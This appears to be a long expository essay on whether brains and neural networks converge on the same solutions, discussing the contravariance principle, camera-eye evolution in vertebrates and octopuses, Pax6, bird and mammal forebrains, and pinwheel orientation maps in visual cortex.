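Cao and Yamins (2021) argue in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* that harder tasks have fewer solutions. They call task A harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B, which makes the solutions to A a subset of the solutions to B. For example, many different networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer can sort real photographs into a thousand categories. Cao and Yamins call this the contravariance principle, and they infer from it that two systems that solve a hard task are likely to be similar.

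An artificial neuron with two inputs makes the argument visible. Suppose it answers "yes" when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is positive. Only the direction of its weights, as an arrow on a flat surface, affects the answer, so every possible neuron is a point on a circle. Each input that must get a "yes" rules out half the circle:

| Inputs that must get a "yes" | Range of directions that work | Average angle between two solutions picked at random |
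|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | 180° | 60° |
| $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ | 90° | 30° |
| $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ | 45° | 15° |

As the task gets harder, separately trained neurons become more alike even though nobody compares them or copies one from another.

The solutions end up close together because they form one unbroken arc, but solutions don't always form a single arc. Suppose the neuron ignores the sign of its total and answers "yes" when the total is far enough from zero in either direction. A set of weights and its exact opposite then always give the same answers. Some solutions will therefore be 180° apart however many examples the task includes, so even a small set of solutions can contain very different ones.

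The argument also needs the two systems to share a task. Labelling photographs and catching mice may both be hard, but solving one does not solve the other, and the definition does not rank them by difficulty. Size also matters, because a network with many spare neurons can solve the same problem in more ways. Cao and Yamins therefore expect the approach to work best with networks just large enough for the task.

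Animals might also share one solution to an easy task only because limited genes or rigid development kept their lineage from trying the alternatives. Cao and Yamins accept that we would then have no reason to expect an artificial network, which lacks that history, to resemble a brain.

Cao and Yamins describe the contravariance principle as a tautology, but whether natural tasks are hard enough to force convergence is an empirical question. Their main evidence comes from vision. Researchers fit the responses of neurons in several areas of the monkey visual system with weighted sums of the responses of a network's units. Networks trained only to label photographs predicted the neurons' responses better than earlier models did. Cao and Yamins add that these networks also predict V1, the first visual area of the cortex, better than Gabor functions or sparse coding do. They conclude that the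 demands of recognising objects shape V1, whereas the first view explains its cells by the economical coding of images alone. But Bosch and colleagues point out that networks with very different architectures and training now match brain data about equally well, especially when the fitting procedure is flexible. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that any particular task shaped the brain's features.

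### A mathematical version

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a version of the argument in *Contravariance Theory*. The first view allows two networks with the same kernel to differ neuron by neuron, but they show that a hard task can rule out such differences.

The proof uses the rule that replaces a neuron's negative totals with zero. This puts a kink in the neuron's response at the point where its total crosses zero. A linear map can stretch and mix the totals of a layer's neurons, but it cannot remove a kink that the next layer depends on. So if a linear map relates two networks both before and after the rule applies, their kinks must occur in the same places, and the neurons must match one to one, apart from scaling. The share of one network's neurons in that layer that have a match in the other satisfies

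$$\text{share matched} \ge \frac{m(\varepsilon)}{d}$$

$d$ is the number of neurons in the layer, and $m(\varepsilon)$ measures difficulty as the smallest number of neurons in that layer whose kinks a network of the given design can use and still keep its error at or below $\varepsilon$. If a layer has 100 neurons and every solution to the task must use at least 80 of them, at least 80 per cent must match.

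A second theorem shows that if the final layers of two networks match up to a linear map, the neurons in their earlier layers match too. It requires the networks to be minimal, which roughly means that no layer contains redundant neurons, and it fails for a vanishingly small set of weights. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between brains and artificial networks is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks. They leave open whether brains and trained networks are minimal, and whether training might favour the weights for which the theorem fails. Matching final layers are also a strong assumption for a cat and an image classifier, which use visual input for different purposes.

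### Several solutions to one task

Experiments on recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back into one another, test how far training on the same task leads networks to the same solution. Huang and colleagues (2025), cited by Yamins and Nayebi, found that harder tasks made the activity of separately trained networks more similar and their weights more different. Harder tasks may therefore make features converge without making circuits converge.

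Sometimes a task fixes only part of a solution. In every training run, the networks in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) had a largely independent group of neurons for the slow theta rhythm. The relations among the groups that produced faster rhythms varied, which the paper attributes to weaker constraints from the task. According to *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021), only some tasks lead to qualitatively different solutions, but networks can vary a good deal in their details even when they all find the same kind of solution.

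Agreement between trained networks may also come from the training method. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trained networks one after another on classic neuroscience tasks and penalised each new network if the activity of earlier ones could predict its own. This produced working solutions that ordinary training misses. Ordinary networks held information in steady patterns of activity, while the alternatives held it in patterns that kept changing. Some of the alternatives did better on difficult inputs unlike those in training. Cao and Yamins could reply that laboratory tasks are easy and should have many solutions, but it remains true that a solution isn't proven to be the only one because ordinary training keeps producing it.

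### What the search for convergence can miss

Comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, also disagree about convergence. Many think crows, apes and octopuses separately evolved a similar general intelligence. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, object that researchers choose the abilities they look for, such as planning and self-control, from a list of human ones. Researchers have called crows "feathered apes", for example, but they don't use crows as the standard for judging people.

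Barton and Barrett argue that thinking cannot be separated from sensing and moving, so different bodies lead to different minds. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, and a severed arm keeps making complex exploratory movements. The motor regions of the octopus's central brain have no body map like the one in mammals. If an octopus and a monkey both solve a problem, that doesn't show that they solve it in the same way. The body also affects how infants do on a classic test in which they must find a hidden object after the experimenter moves it from one place to another. Infants who fail can pass if researchers put weights on their arms at the right moment, which suggests that the test doesn't measure only their idea of the object.

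Barton and Barrett accept some cases of convergence as evidence that natural selection favoured a trait. For example, vertebrates, octopuses and their relatives, and arthropods such as insects separately evolved complex centralised brains, and all three groups include animals that move in complex ways. Barton and Barrett's paper shows how easily a comparison can exaggerate similarity if all the tests are based on one species. But it is an argument about method and does not compare the features of neurons across species, so it cannot show how much those features differ.

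### Which constraints matter, and does scale remove them?

Research on artificial networks carries a similar risk. Bosch and colleagues note that people took the photographs, chose the categories and modelled many network designs on the brain. So networks with different architectures may still share a human Umwelt, which would explain why they align with each other and with human brains.

But researchers can always find a shared constraint when two systems align, and a differing one when they don't. Bosch and colleagues say that constraints can overlap at a deeper structural level even when they look different, which makes it even easier to explain results after the fact. Unless researchers say in advance which constraints matter and how much, no result could count against the hypothesis. Universalists can protect their view in a similar way, by saying that any system that differs is not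 capable enough.

Bosch and colleagues propose to replace the search for a single best model of the brain with a search for clusters of systems that share representations, followed by tests of which constraints put them there. They recommend several ways to sample more widely:

- architectures beyond the two dominant types, convolutional networks and transformers, including recurrent networks and networks whose units have positions on a sheet, as neurons in the cortex do;
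- data from other species and other senses, such as smell and echolocation;
- objectives other than object classification;
- limits on energy and wiring, and bodies through which networks can act.

They also want more sensitive measures, because a comparison can hide real differences if it has many adjustable parameters or averages over large parts of the brain.

Researchers could test this hypothesis by training networks on images filtered to match a bee's photoreceptors, giving them a foraging task, and predicting beforehand that the networks will align better with bees than with people. Changing the filter and the task separately would show which of them matters. If the networks aligned with people as well as ordinary image classifiers do, the hypothesis would be in doubt.

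Universalists can reply that niches matter less as systems grow. A model trained on a large part of the web has many more tasks than a bee, and Huh and colleagues credit Cao and Yamins with the idea that each added demand leaves fewer possible solutions. Bosch and colleagues answer that a bee with a bigger brain and more data would still not represent the world as a person does. They also doubt that one giant model covering every Umwelt would be a good model of any one animal. Only parts of it would resemble the animal's representations, and it would need some way to select the information relevant to that animal.

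This answer is more convincing for bees than for artificial networks. A bee keeps its eyes and wings however large its brain becomes, whereas developers can give a network new kinds of data. So far, though, most of the data has been pictures and text that people made, so the growing similarity of large models fits both positions. The measured similarity may also partly reflect a growing number of chance correlations, as work by Gröger and colleagues cited in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests. A better test would be to train a series of ever larger models on the signals that another species receives. Universalists would expect these models to grow more like models trained on human data, while Bosch and colleagues would expect a systematic difference to remain.

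## Third view: the likeness is inherited, with eyes as the test case

Shared input statistics or tasks can make unrelated systems alike, but related animals may have inherited the likeness, as cats and macaques may have inherited their simple cells. To tell which, one has to work out how many times the trait evolved.

### Counting origins on a family tree

Biologists start from a family tree built from other evidence, usually DNA sequences. They mark which living species have the trait and look for the history with the fewest changes. Suppose ten species, A to J, have the trait and are the only living descendants of one ancestor. Their closest relative, K, lacks the trait, and so does the next closest, L.

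| Possible history | Gains | Losses | Changes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ancestor of A to J gained the trait | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| An ancestor shared with K gained it, and K lost it | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| An ancestor shared with K and L gained it, and both lost it | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Each of the ten species gained it separately | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The simplest history has a single gain, so the ten species count as one case. If all ten live in forests, that doesn't show that forests favour the trait, because one gain in one forest-dwelling ancestor would produce the same pattern. The same problem arises when developers build trained networks from one another. The relatives without the trait matter as much as the species with it, because without K and L nobody could tell whether the trait is as old as the ancestor of the ten or far older.

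The same method works for camera eyes, in which light enters through one opening and a lens focuses an image on a retina. Vertebrates have them, and so do octopuses and squid, which are molluscs. Yoshida and Ogura (2011) point out in *Genetic mechanisms involved in the evolution of the cephalopod camera eye* that other molluscs have mirror, pinhole or compound eyes. Insects have compound eyes, and nematode worms have no eyes. Tunicates (sea squirts), close relatives of vertebrates, have no camera eyes. The nautilus, a shelled relative of the octopus, has a pinhole eye without a lens.

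If vertebrates and octopuses evolved camera eyes separately, this small evolutionary tree needs two gains. If their common ancestor already had a camera eye, the tree needs one gain and four losses: in the tunicates, in the line that led to insects and nematodes, in the nautilus, and in the other molluscs.

This count is biased against a single origin because it treats gains and losses as equally likely. Losing an eye is easier than evolving one, and cavefish have lost theirs repeatedly. If one gain is as improbable as $w$ losses, two origins are equivalent to $2w$ losses and one origin with four losses is equivalent to $w + 4$, so a single origin is the better explanation when $w > 4$. But the real tree contains many more groups without camera eyes, and each one that requires a separate loss raises that threshold. McCune and Schimenti (2012), in *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand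 the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits*, conclude from such trees that the common ancestor of molluscs and vertebrates had no camera eye.

### Two camera eyes compared

The eyes themselves provide a further test, because two organs that descend from one ancestral organ usually share details that their function doesn't require, such as the matching bones in an arm and a flipper. Human and octopus eyes look very similar at first. *Comparative Analysis of Gene Expression for Convergent Evolution of Camera Eye* (Ogura et al., 2004) matches them part by part, from the eyelid and cornea through the iris and lens to the retina. The differences are in how the parts form and what they are made of.

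| | Human eye | Octopus eye |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the retina in the embryo | the tissue that also forms the brain | the skin, which folds inwards in several steps |
| Direction of the light receptors | away from the light | towards the light |
| Blind spot | yes | no |
| Membrane that holds the light-catching pigment | grows from a cilium, a hair-like projection of the cell | forms many tiny finger-like projections |
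| Lens proteins | encoded by one set of genes | mostly encoded by a different set |
| Focusing | muscles change the shape of the lens | muscles move the lens |
| Polarised light | hardly detectable | detectable |

The human eye has a blind spot because of the direction its receptors face. The nerve fibres run across the front of the retina, between the receptors and the light, and have to pass through the retina to reach the brain. There is no room for receptors where they pass through. Octopus nerve fibres leave from the back of the retina, so the octopus eye has no blind spot.

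Lens proteins, called crystallins, also have separate histories. A lens needs proteins that stay clear when a cell packs them tightly, and many proteins can do this. According to *The new biology*, different lineages therefore recruited proteins that already served other functions, in many cases only recently in evolutionary terms. The main octopus crystallins, for example, derive from an enzyme that helps cells dispose of toxins.

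The wiring behind the eye also differs. In vertebrates, the nerve fibres from each eye form a single bundle, and most cross to the opposite side of the brain. *Neural Organization of the Optic Lobe Changes Steadily*, a study of cuttlefish, describes a different arrangement in cephalopods, the group that includes cuttlefish, octopuses and squid. Their fibres don't form one bundle, and most go to the optic lobe, the visual part of the brain, on the same side as the eye. On the way, they cross over from top to bottom, which turns the upside-down image the right way up. In mammals, the visual cortex's map of the image stays upside down.

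Physics explains much of what the two eyes have in common. An eye forms an image only if each receptor receives light from a small range of directions. A pinhole can do this, but it lets in little light. A receptor 10 millimetres behind a hole 1 millimetre wide receives light from a cone about 6 degrees across. Widening the hole to 4 millimetres lets in 16 times as much light but widens the cone to about 23 degrees, which makes the image much blurrier. A lens largely avoids this trade-off because it bends all the light from one direction towards one point. The retina must lie where that light comes together, and the image a single lens forms there is always upside down.

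Water further constrains the design of an eye. The cornea does most of the focusing in a human eye, but it does almost none under water, because light hardly bends when it passes from water into tissue that is mostly water. A small underwater eye therefore needs a strong lens, in practice a round one. If a round lens had the same density throughout, rays passing near its edge would bend too sharply and blur the image. Fish and squid lenses both avoid this by being densest in the middle and less dense towards the surface.

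Optics therefore fixes the opening, the lens, the curved retina and the distance between them. The two eyes differ in which tissue becomes the retina, which way the receptors face and which proteins make up the lens, none of which optics fixes. We would expect this if the eyes evolved separately under the same physical laws, and it makes the camera eye a better example of constraints imposed by the task and surroundings than of inheritance.

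### How long an eye takes to evolve

Separate origins would be hard to believe if a camera eye took an enormous time to evolve. Nilsson and Pelger (1994), in *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, calculated an upper limit. They began with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells between a transparent layer and a layer of dark pigment. In their sequence the patch sinks into a cup, the opening narrows, and a lens forms in it and gradually comes into focus. They broke this sequence into 1,829 steps, each of which changed one measurement, such as a length or a protein density, by 1 per cent and let the eye pick up more spatial detail. The total change is

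$$1.01^{1829} \approx 80{,}000{,}000$$

which is the equivalent of stretching one measurement 80 million times over.

They then estimated how much a measurement could change in one generation. They assumed that half of the variation between individuals is heritable, that the measurement typically varies by 1 per cent around its average, and that selection is weak, with an intensity of 0.01. The change per generation is the product of the three:

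$$0.5 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.00005$$

or 0.005 per cent. The number of generations $n$ must therefore satisfy

$$1.00005^{\,n} \approx 80{,}000{,}000 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \approx 364{,}000$$

For a small sea animal that reproduces once a year, this is less than 0.1 per cent of the time since animals with complex eyes first appeared in the fossil record.

The estimate is pessimistic about the speed of selection, and it adds up all the changes as if they happened one after another. It is generous in assuming that selection constantly favours sharper vision, starting with working receptors and pigment cells, and leaving out the brain. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* describes a program for re-running the model under other assumptions. It reports early results that support the original figure, but notes that the model covers only the geometry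 of an isolated eye. *The Evolution of Complex Organs* points out that the work is a calculation, though people sometimes wrongly call it a computer simulation. The calculation shows that the shape of an eye can evolve quickly, which left ample time for it to happen more than once, but it doesn't show how often it did.

Nilsson (2009), in *The evolution of eyes and visually guided behaviour*, later argued that eyes evolved as animals took on new visual tasks one by one, because selection acts on eyes through what an animal does with the information. An animal can tell day from night with just a pigment that responds to light. To swim towards or away from light, it also needs a dark screen on one side of the receptor. Comparing brightness across a scene takes more sensitive receptors with folded membranes, and focusing optics came last. Most lineages never took up the tasks that make a lens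 worthwhile.

### Pax6 and the genes behind eyes

In 1977 a well-known survey concluded that light receptors had evolved separately between 40 and 65 times. Later genetic evidence made that conclusion look doubtful. All animals that see use opsins, a family of related proteins that catch light. In the 1990s researchers also found that mutations in corresponding genes, *Pax6* in vertebrates and *eyeless* in flies, damage the eyes of mice, people and fruit flies. The proteins these genes encode attach to DNA and switch other genes on or off.

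In 1995, Georg Halder, Patrick Callaerts and Walter Gehring switched on the fly's gene in the larval tissues that become the wings, legs and antennae, where it is normally inactive. The adult flies grew extra eyes on those body parts. The mouse gene had the same effect in flies, as *Primer and interviews* recounts, although the lineages that led to mice and flies separated more than 500 million years ago. Gehring and Kazuho Ikeo argued in 1999 that the eyes of vertebrates and cephalopods therefore descend from a single prototype eye in their common ancestor.

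But the mouse gene made the flies grow fly eyes, with the many small lenses of a compound eye. The protein started a programme that the fly's own genes carried out, so the experiment shows that the switch is ancient but doesn't show how old the eye is. In *Pax6 in Collembola*, Hou, Li and Luan (2016) put *Pax6* from an eyeless species of springtail, a tiny soil animal related to insects, into flies. It still caused the flies to grow extra eyes, even though it was much weaker at switching on other genes than *Pax6* from a springtail with eyes. An animal can therefore keep a gene that is able to start an eye without having an eye itself. Mice also need *Pax6* to form a nose, so an ancestor could have used it for something other than image-forming eyes.

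McCune and Schimenti reject the single-origin argument for a related reason. In their view, a claim of homology has to name both the trait and the group that inherited it. *Pax6* is a homology of the Bilateria, the group of animals with a left and a right side, which includes flies, octopuses and people. The vertebrate eye is a homology of vertebrates, and the cephalopod eye is a homology of cephalopods. Both lineages used the same ancient gene to build a new organ, which is another case of deep homology. Similarly, *Distal-less*, which helps build legs in flies, also helps form the spots on butterfly wings, though legs and spots are different structures.

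A shared network of genes would be better evidence of inheritance than a single shared gene, because lineages are less likely to recruit a whole set of interacting genes separately. The biologist Günter Wagner proposed that homologous organs share a core network that gives them their identity. McCune and Schimenti accept this if the network is present throughout the group that has the organ. Eyes don't meet this condition across the Bilateria, because the networks that build insect and vertebrate eyes differ. Their positions in the embryo also count against a single origin. *Gene expression mapping of the neuroectoderm across phyla* reports that the tissue that becomes a compound eye lies in a fundamentally different place from the tissue that becomes a vertebrate eye, and concludes that eyes evolved several times from ancestral light-sensing cells.

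Ogura and colleagues made the strongest genetic case for inheritance in the octopus. They sequenced 16,432 fragments of messenger RNA from the eyes of adult octopuses and identified 1,052 distinct genes that matched known proteins. Of these, 729, or 69 per cent, were also active in the human eye. They estimated that 1,019 of the 1,052 already existed in the common ancestor of octopuses and humans. They concluded that camera eyes could evolve twice because both lineages had inherited the same large set of genes.

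These numbers are less impressive than they look, because most genes active in an eye do routine work that every cell needs, so any two tissues will share many. To check for this, Ogura and colleagues also compared the octopus eye with human connective tissue. Using one database for both comparisons, they found that the octopus eye shared 162 genes with the human eye and 44 with connective tissue. However, the human eye sample was larger, with 3,809 entries against 2,430. Scaling up the connective-tissue figure in proportion gives about 69 genes, which reduces the ratio from almost four to a little over two. The overlap with the eye is probably real, but the 69 per cent figure comes from a much larger database and has no matching comparison with connective tissue.

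The age of the genes does not show that they are eye genes either. Of the 1,019 ancestral genes, 714 also exist in nematodes, which have no eyes. Ogura and colleagues found only 57 genes that vertebrates and octopuses share but the other animals they examined lack. Fourteen of these were present in every vertebrate they checked, and only five of the fourteen had a known role in eyes.

Jellyfish provide a contrast because eyes arose separately nine or more times within their branch of the animal kingdom, the cnidarians, according to Picciani, Berger and colleagues (2025) in *Comparative Analysis of Convergent Jellyfish Eyes Reveals Extensive Differences in Expression*. They compared active genes in tissue with and without eyes from three cnidarian species whose eyes had evolved separately. Only a small proportion of the gene activity in the eye tissue was shared across lineages. Eyes can therefore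 evolve repeatedly without reusing most of the same genes.

Shared genes still affect how strongly the octopus eye supports convergence. Vertebrates and cephalopods both inherited opsins and *Pax6*, so each of these counts as one origin, whereas the lens and the image-forming eye arose at least twice. The inherited parts may have made eyes easier to evolve, but they didn't determine the design, since flies inherited them too and have compound eyes.

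### Recordings from the octopus brain

Animals with similar eyes don't necessarily have similar brains. The last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates had nothing like either animal's visual system, so similarities in how their neurons process images would be a much closer precedent for universality than similar lenses. Until recently, nobody could check for these similarities because no one had recorded visual responses in a cephalopod's central brain.

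In *Functional organization of visual responses in the octopus optic lobe*, Pungor, Allen and colleagues (2023) used a microscope and a dye that glows when neurons are active to record responses while an octopus saw patches of light and dark. Many neurons had small receptive fields. Some locations in the optic lobe responded to light patches (ON responses) and some to dark ones (OFF responses), as in vertebrates. Neighbouring parts of the lobe responded to neighbouring parts of the scene, so the lobe contains a map of the image. OFF responses emerged only after the first stage, and neurons in deeper layers were more selective about patch size.

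Some of this similarity was easy to predict. An eye that forms an image delivers information sorted by position, and neurons that compare neighbouring points need shorter connections if they lie next to each other. These facts are enough to predict a map and small receptive fields without any common ancestor. The separation of light from dark is more interesting, because a visual system could in principle signal both with the same cells. Vertebrates separate them in the retina, using cell types whose ancestry matters for comparisons between species, whereas the octopus separates them in the brain.

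Pungor and colleagues also found that the octopus handles the spatial layout of light and dark patches asymmetrically, a difference they suggest may suit underwater scenes. A map of responses to patches cannot show whether octopuses have anything like simple cells, because a Gabor-like receptive field is a much more specific feature than a map.

Octopus and cuttlefish optic lobes also contain columns of cells running from the surface inwards. *Neural Organization of the Optic Lobe Changes Steadily* compares these with columns in the mammalian visual cortex and the insect optic lobe, and finds that cephalopod wiring is more like that of insects than that of vertebrates. Wiring alone isn't enough to show whether this is because cephalopods and insects share a task or because they are more closely related to each other than either is to vertebrates.

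### Bird and mammal forebrains

Birds and mammals are a harder case because they share more history. Their last common ancestor lived about 320 million years ago (Zaremba, 2025, *Development and Evolution of pallial cell types and structures in amniotes*). Both are amniotes, the group that contains mammals, birds and other reptiles. All amniotes have a pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. In mammals most of it is neocortex, a sheet with six layers, while much of a bird's pallium consists of clusters of cells.

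In the 1960s Harvey Karten noticed that the two arrangements process sensory information through similar circuits. He proposed that birds and mammals had inherited corresponding cells, which ended up in layers in mammals and in clusters in birds. *Evolution of Pallial Areas and Networks Involved in Sociality* explains that the bird clusters and the neocortex grow from different compartments of the embryonic pallium, which is a problem for his proposal.

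Several 2025 papers in *Science* addressed the question with methods that can track thousands of single cells. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues compared chicks, geckos and mice. They determined when and where the neurons at each stage of a sensory circuit arise in the embryo, and which genes those neurons use. Neurons that do corresponding jobs arise at different times and in different regions in the three animals, and the excitatory neurons, which activate the cells they connect to, begin to differ in gene activity early in development. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), co-author Marco Grillo compared the circuits to the wings of birds and bats.

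Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, found that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron, the kind that quiets other cells, with other amniotes. Excitatory neurons in the hippocampal region, which is important for memory, are also similar across amniotes, but those in other parts of the pallium have diverged. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, from the same set of papers, emphasizes the similarities between birds and mammals more. It compares cells by their enhancers, stretches of DNA that control when genes are active.

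The case for separate origins is weaker here than for the camera eye. Chicks, geckos and mice all have comparable sensory circuits, so counting changes on the family tree alone would favour a single origin in their common ancestor. The argument for convergence relies on differences in development, but development can change while an inherited organ stays in place. Sharks, newts and birds inherited their guts from a common ancestor, yet the gut forms from different parts of the embryo in each. However, the bird and mammal circuits differ in several ways, including where and when their neurons arise and which genes they use, and each additional difference makes a single ancestral circuit harder to defend.

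Zaremba and colleagues also found convergence within a single brain. Two regions of the bird pallium, one near the top and one lower down, develop from different parts of the embryo, but their excitatory neurons use increasingly similar sets of genes late in development. Both regions receive sensory signals, which suggests that a neuron's gene activity can depend on its role as well as its place of origin. However, every cell in a bird carries the same genome, so the two regions could also be using the same inherited programme, and their similarity is not a case of two lineages evolving the same solution independently.

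## Fourth view: rules of cortical growth, with orientation maps as the test case

A genome is far too small to list every connection in a brain. Young neurons instead follow general rules, such as growing towards a chemical signal or strengthening connections between cells that are active together. The fourth view is that such rules produce the same cells, or the same arrangement of cells, wherever they operate. The similarity would then come from the shared process rather than from a purpose or a common ancestor, as with the evenly spaced ripples that wind makes on any dry beach.

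The primary visual cortex, V1, is a good place to test this view because mammals arrange the same kind of cell in two quite different ways.

### Pinwheels and salt-and-pepper

An electrode that goes straight down into a cat's V1 passes through a column of cells that prefer the same orientation. If the electrode moves sideways instead, the preferred orientation usually changes a little at each step and returns to its starting value after about a millimetre. Seen from above, the columns form a map with points, called pinwheels, where all the orientations meet like the spokes of a wheel. Macaques, ferrets and tree shrews (small mammals related to primates) also have such maps. According to *Coverage, continuity, and visual cortical architecture*, the pattern never exactly repeats, but the pinwheels are not placed at random.

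Mice, rats and squirrels also have cells that prefer particular orientations, but neighbouring cells prefer unrelated ones, mixed like salt and pepper. The mixing is not perfect. Schmidt and Wolf (2021), in *Punctuated evolution of visual cortical circuits?*, cite evidence that mouse cells within a vertical cluster about 0.03 millimetres wide tend to have similar preferences. In both layouts, neighbouring parts of V1 respond to neighbouring parts of the scene, so the layouts differ only in how orientations are arranged within that larger map.

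### Oriented cells from chance wiring

Hubel and Wiesel found in 1963 that kittens with no visual experience already have cells tuned to orientation, and that cells with similar preferences lie together. Experience of natural scenes therefore cannot have created the basic pattern in the kitten, although natural selection could have built it in.

Ringach (2007), in *On the Origin of the Functional Architecture of the Cortex*, proposed a simpler source, the positions of cells in the retina. Ganglion cells, which send signals out of the eye, include ON cells, which respond to light, and OFF cells, which respond to dark. Cells of each kind are spaced fairly regularly, but the positions of the two kinds are independent, except that two cells can't occupy the same spot. As a result, an ON cell's nearest neighbour is often an OFF cell.

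In Ringach's model, each cell in the geniculate relay passes on the signal of one ganglion cell, and each cortical cell adds up the signals that arrive close to it. Its receptive field is

$$R(x) = \sum_j s_j\; e^{-d_j^2/2\sigma_c^2}\; e^{-|x-x_j|^2/2\sigma_r^2}$$

The receptive field of ganglion cell $j$ is centred at $x_j$, and $s_j$ is $+1$ for an ON cell and $-1$ for an OFF cell. The distance $d_j$ is measured across the cortex, from the cortical cell to the point where the signal from ganglion cell $j$ arrives. The size of a ganglion cell's field is $\sigma_r$, and the reach of the cortical cell is $\sigma_c$, which is so short that only a few inputs matter. Both exponentials are circularly symmetric, so nothing in the formula favours any orientation.

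Orientation arises anyway. Suppose two inputs dominate, an ON cell at a distance $a$ to the left of the origin and an OFF cell at the same distance to the right, with equal weights. The sum is then proportional to

$$-\,e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2\sigma_r^2}\;\sinh\!\left(\frac{a\,x}{\sigma_r^2}\right)$$

The function $\sinh$ is negative to the left of zero, zero at the origin and positive to the right. The field is therefore excitatory on the left and inhibitory on the right, with a straight vertical border, and the cell responds best to a vertical edge. In general, the preferred orientation is perpendicular to the line that joins the pair. Further along the cortex, the weights shift gradually to another pair, usually at a different angle, so the preferred orientation rotates.

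Ringach's simulated maps contained pinwheels and looked much like those of cats. The model also explains why many simple cells have two main zones and respond best to edges. It predicts that blocking either the ON or the OFF cells during development should prevent normal orientation tuning. But the simulated cells have shorter excitatory and inhibitory zones than real simple cells. The model also covers only the initial wiring, before activity and vision refine it.

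If Ringach is right, a cell can become an edge detector just by sampling a few neighbouring inputs, so the presence of edge detectors does not prove that the brain has found an efficient code. The two explanations are compatible, because sparse coding could still explain why selection kept a growth rule that produces these cells.

### Maps that organise themselves

Other models start from the connections between cortical neurons. The neurons begin with weak, disordered preferences. Neighbours excite each other, which makes their preferences alike, and neurons further apart inhibit each other, which makes their preferences differ.

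A row of neurons shows why this produces a regular pattern. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each neuron prefers either vertical or horizontal, with a strength that can vary. The neurons one place away on either side pull it towards their own preference with strength 1, and those three places away push it towards the opposite preference with strength 1. If the preference varies along the row as a wave with a length of $\lambda$ places, the wave grows at the rate

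$$G(\lambda) = 2\cos\frac{2\pi}{\lambda} - 2\cos\frac{6\pi}{\lambda}$$

| Pattern along the row | Growth rate |
|---|---|
| All neurons alike | 0 |
| Wave of 12 places | 1.7 |
| Wave of 6 places | 3 |
| Wave of 3 places | −3 |

The wave that repeats every 6 places, twice the inhibition distance, outgrows the others whatever the starting state. So the reach of the connections sets the distance between columns, and no gene has to specify where any column goes. On a two-dimensional sheet with all orientations, waves grow in many directions at once. Their sum has isolated points, called pinwheels, where the preferences cancel and around which the preferred orientation runs through the whole range.

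The models differ in what happens to the pinwheels next. Orientation turns either clockwise or anticlockwise around a pinwheel's centre, and two pinwheels that turn in opposite directions can meet and cancel. In many models the pinwheels vanish in this way or settle into a regular lattice. *Coordinated Optimization of Visual Cortical Maps (I) Symmetry-based Analysis* reports that many of both kinds of model do not match the layout of real maps, and that models dominated by long-range interactions reproduce it.

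### Counting pinwheels

*Universality in the Evolution of Orientation Columns in the Visual Cortex* (Kaschube, Schnabel and colleagues, 2010) measured the layout of real maps from ferrets, tree shrews and galagos (small nocturnal primates). Researchers make such maps by showing an animal striped patterns and filming the surface of its cortex, where active areas reflect slightly less light.

The column spacing $\Lambda$ is the distance between neighbouring areas that prefer the same orientation. If an area $A$ contains $N$ pinwheels, the pinwheel density is

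$$\rho = \frac{N\,\Lambda^2}{A}$$

or the average number of pinwheels in a square whose side is one column spacing. For example, 40 pinwheels in 20 square millimetres with a spacing of 1.25 millimetres give a density of 3.1. Because the spacing enters the formula, a cortex with columns twice as wide and a quarter as many pinwheels has the same density. Schottdorf, Keil and colleagues (2015), in *Random Wiring, Ganglion Cell Mosaics, and the Functional Architecture*, later repeated the analysis and added cats:

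| Animal | Number of maps | Pinwheel density | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferret | 82 | 3.14 | 3.06–3.23 |
| Tree shrew | 26 | 3.08 | 2.99–3.16 |
| Galago | 9 | 3.12 | 2.93–3.27 |
| Cat | 13 | 3.24 | 3.06–3.42 |
| Ferret raised in the dark | 21 | 3.30 | 3.16–3.42 |

The first four densities are statistically indistinguishable from one another and from $\pi$, about 3.14, the value that the long-range model of Kaschube and colleagues predicts. Ferrets raised in the dark have a slightly higher density, but their maps are close to normal, so visual experience evidently does not create the map. Schmidt and Wolf add that raising animals among stripes of one orientation can change how much of the map prefers that orientation but does not erase the columns.

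A density of $\pi$ is less remarkable than it sounds. A chance mixture of waves that run in all directions has a predictable density too. If $k$ is the number of cycles per millimetre in each wave, and the angle brackets stand for averages, the density is

$$\rho = \pi\,\frac{\langle k^2\rangle}{\langle k\rangle^2}$$

which equals $\pi$ when every wave has the same length. When the lengths vary, it is higher. If half the waves have 0.7 cycles per millimetre and half have 1.3, for example, the density is $1.09\,\pi$, or 3.4. So $\pi$ by itself doesn't reveal an orderly process, and the evidence lies in the combination of $\pi$ with other measurements. The average distance from a pinwheel to its nearest neighbour, for instance, is about 0.36 column spacings in all four species, and the density varies from patch to patch by similar amounts.

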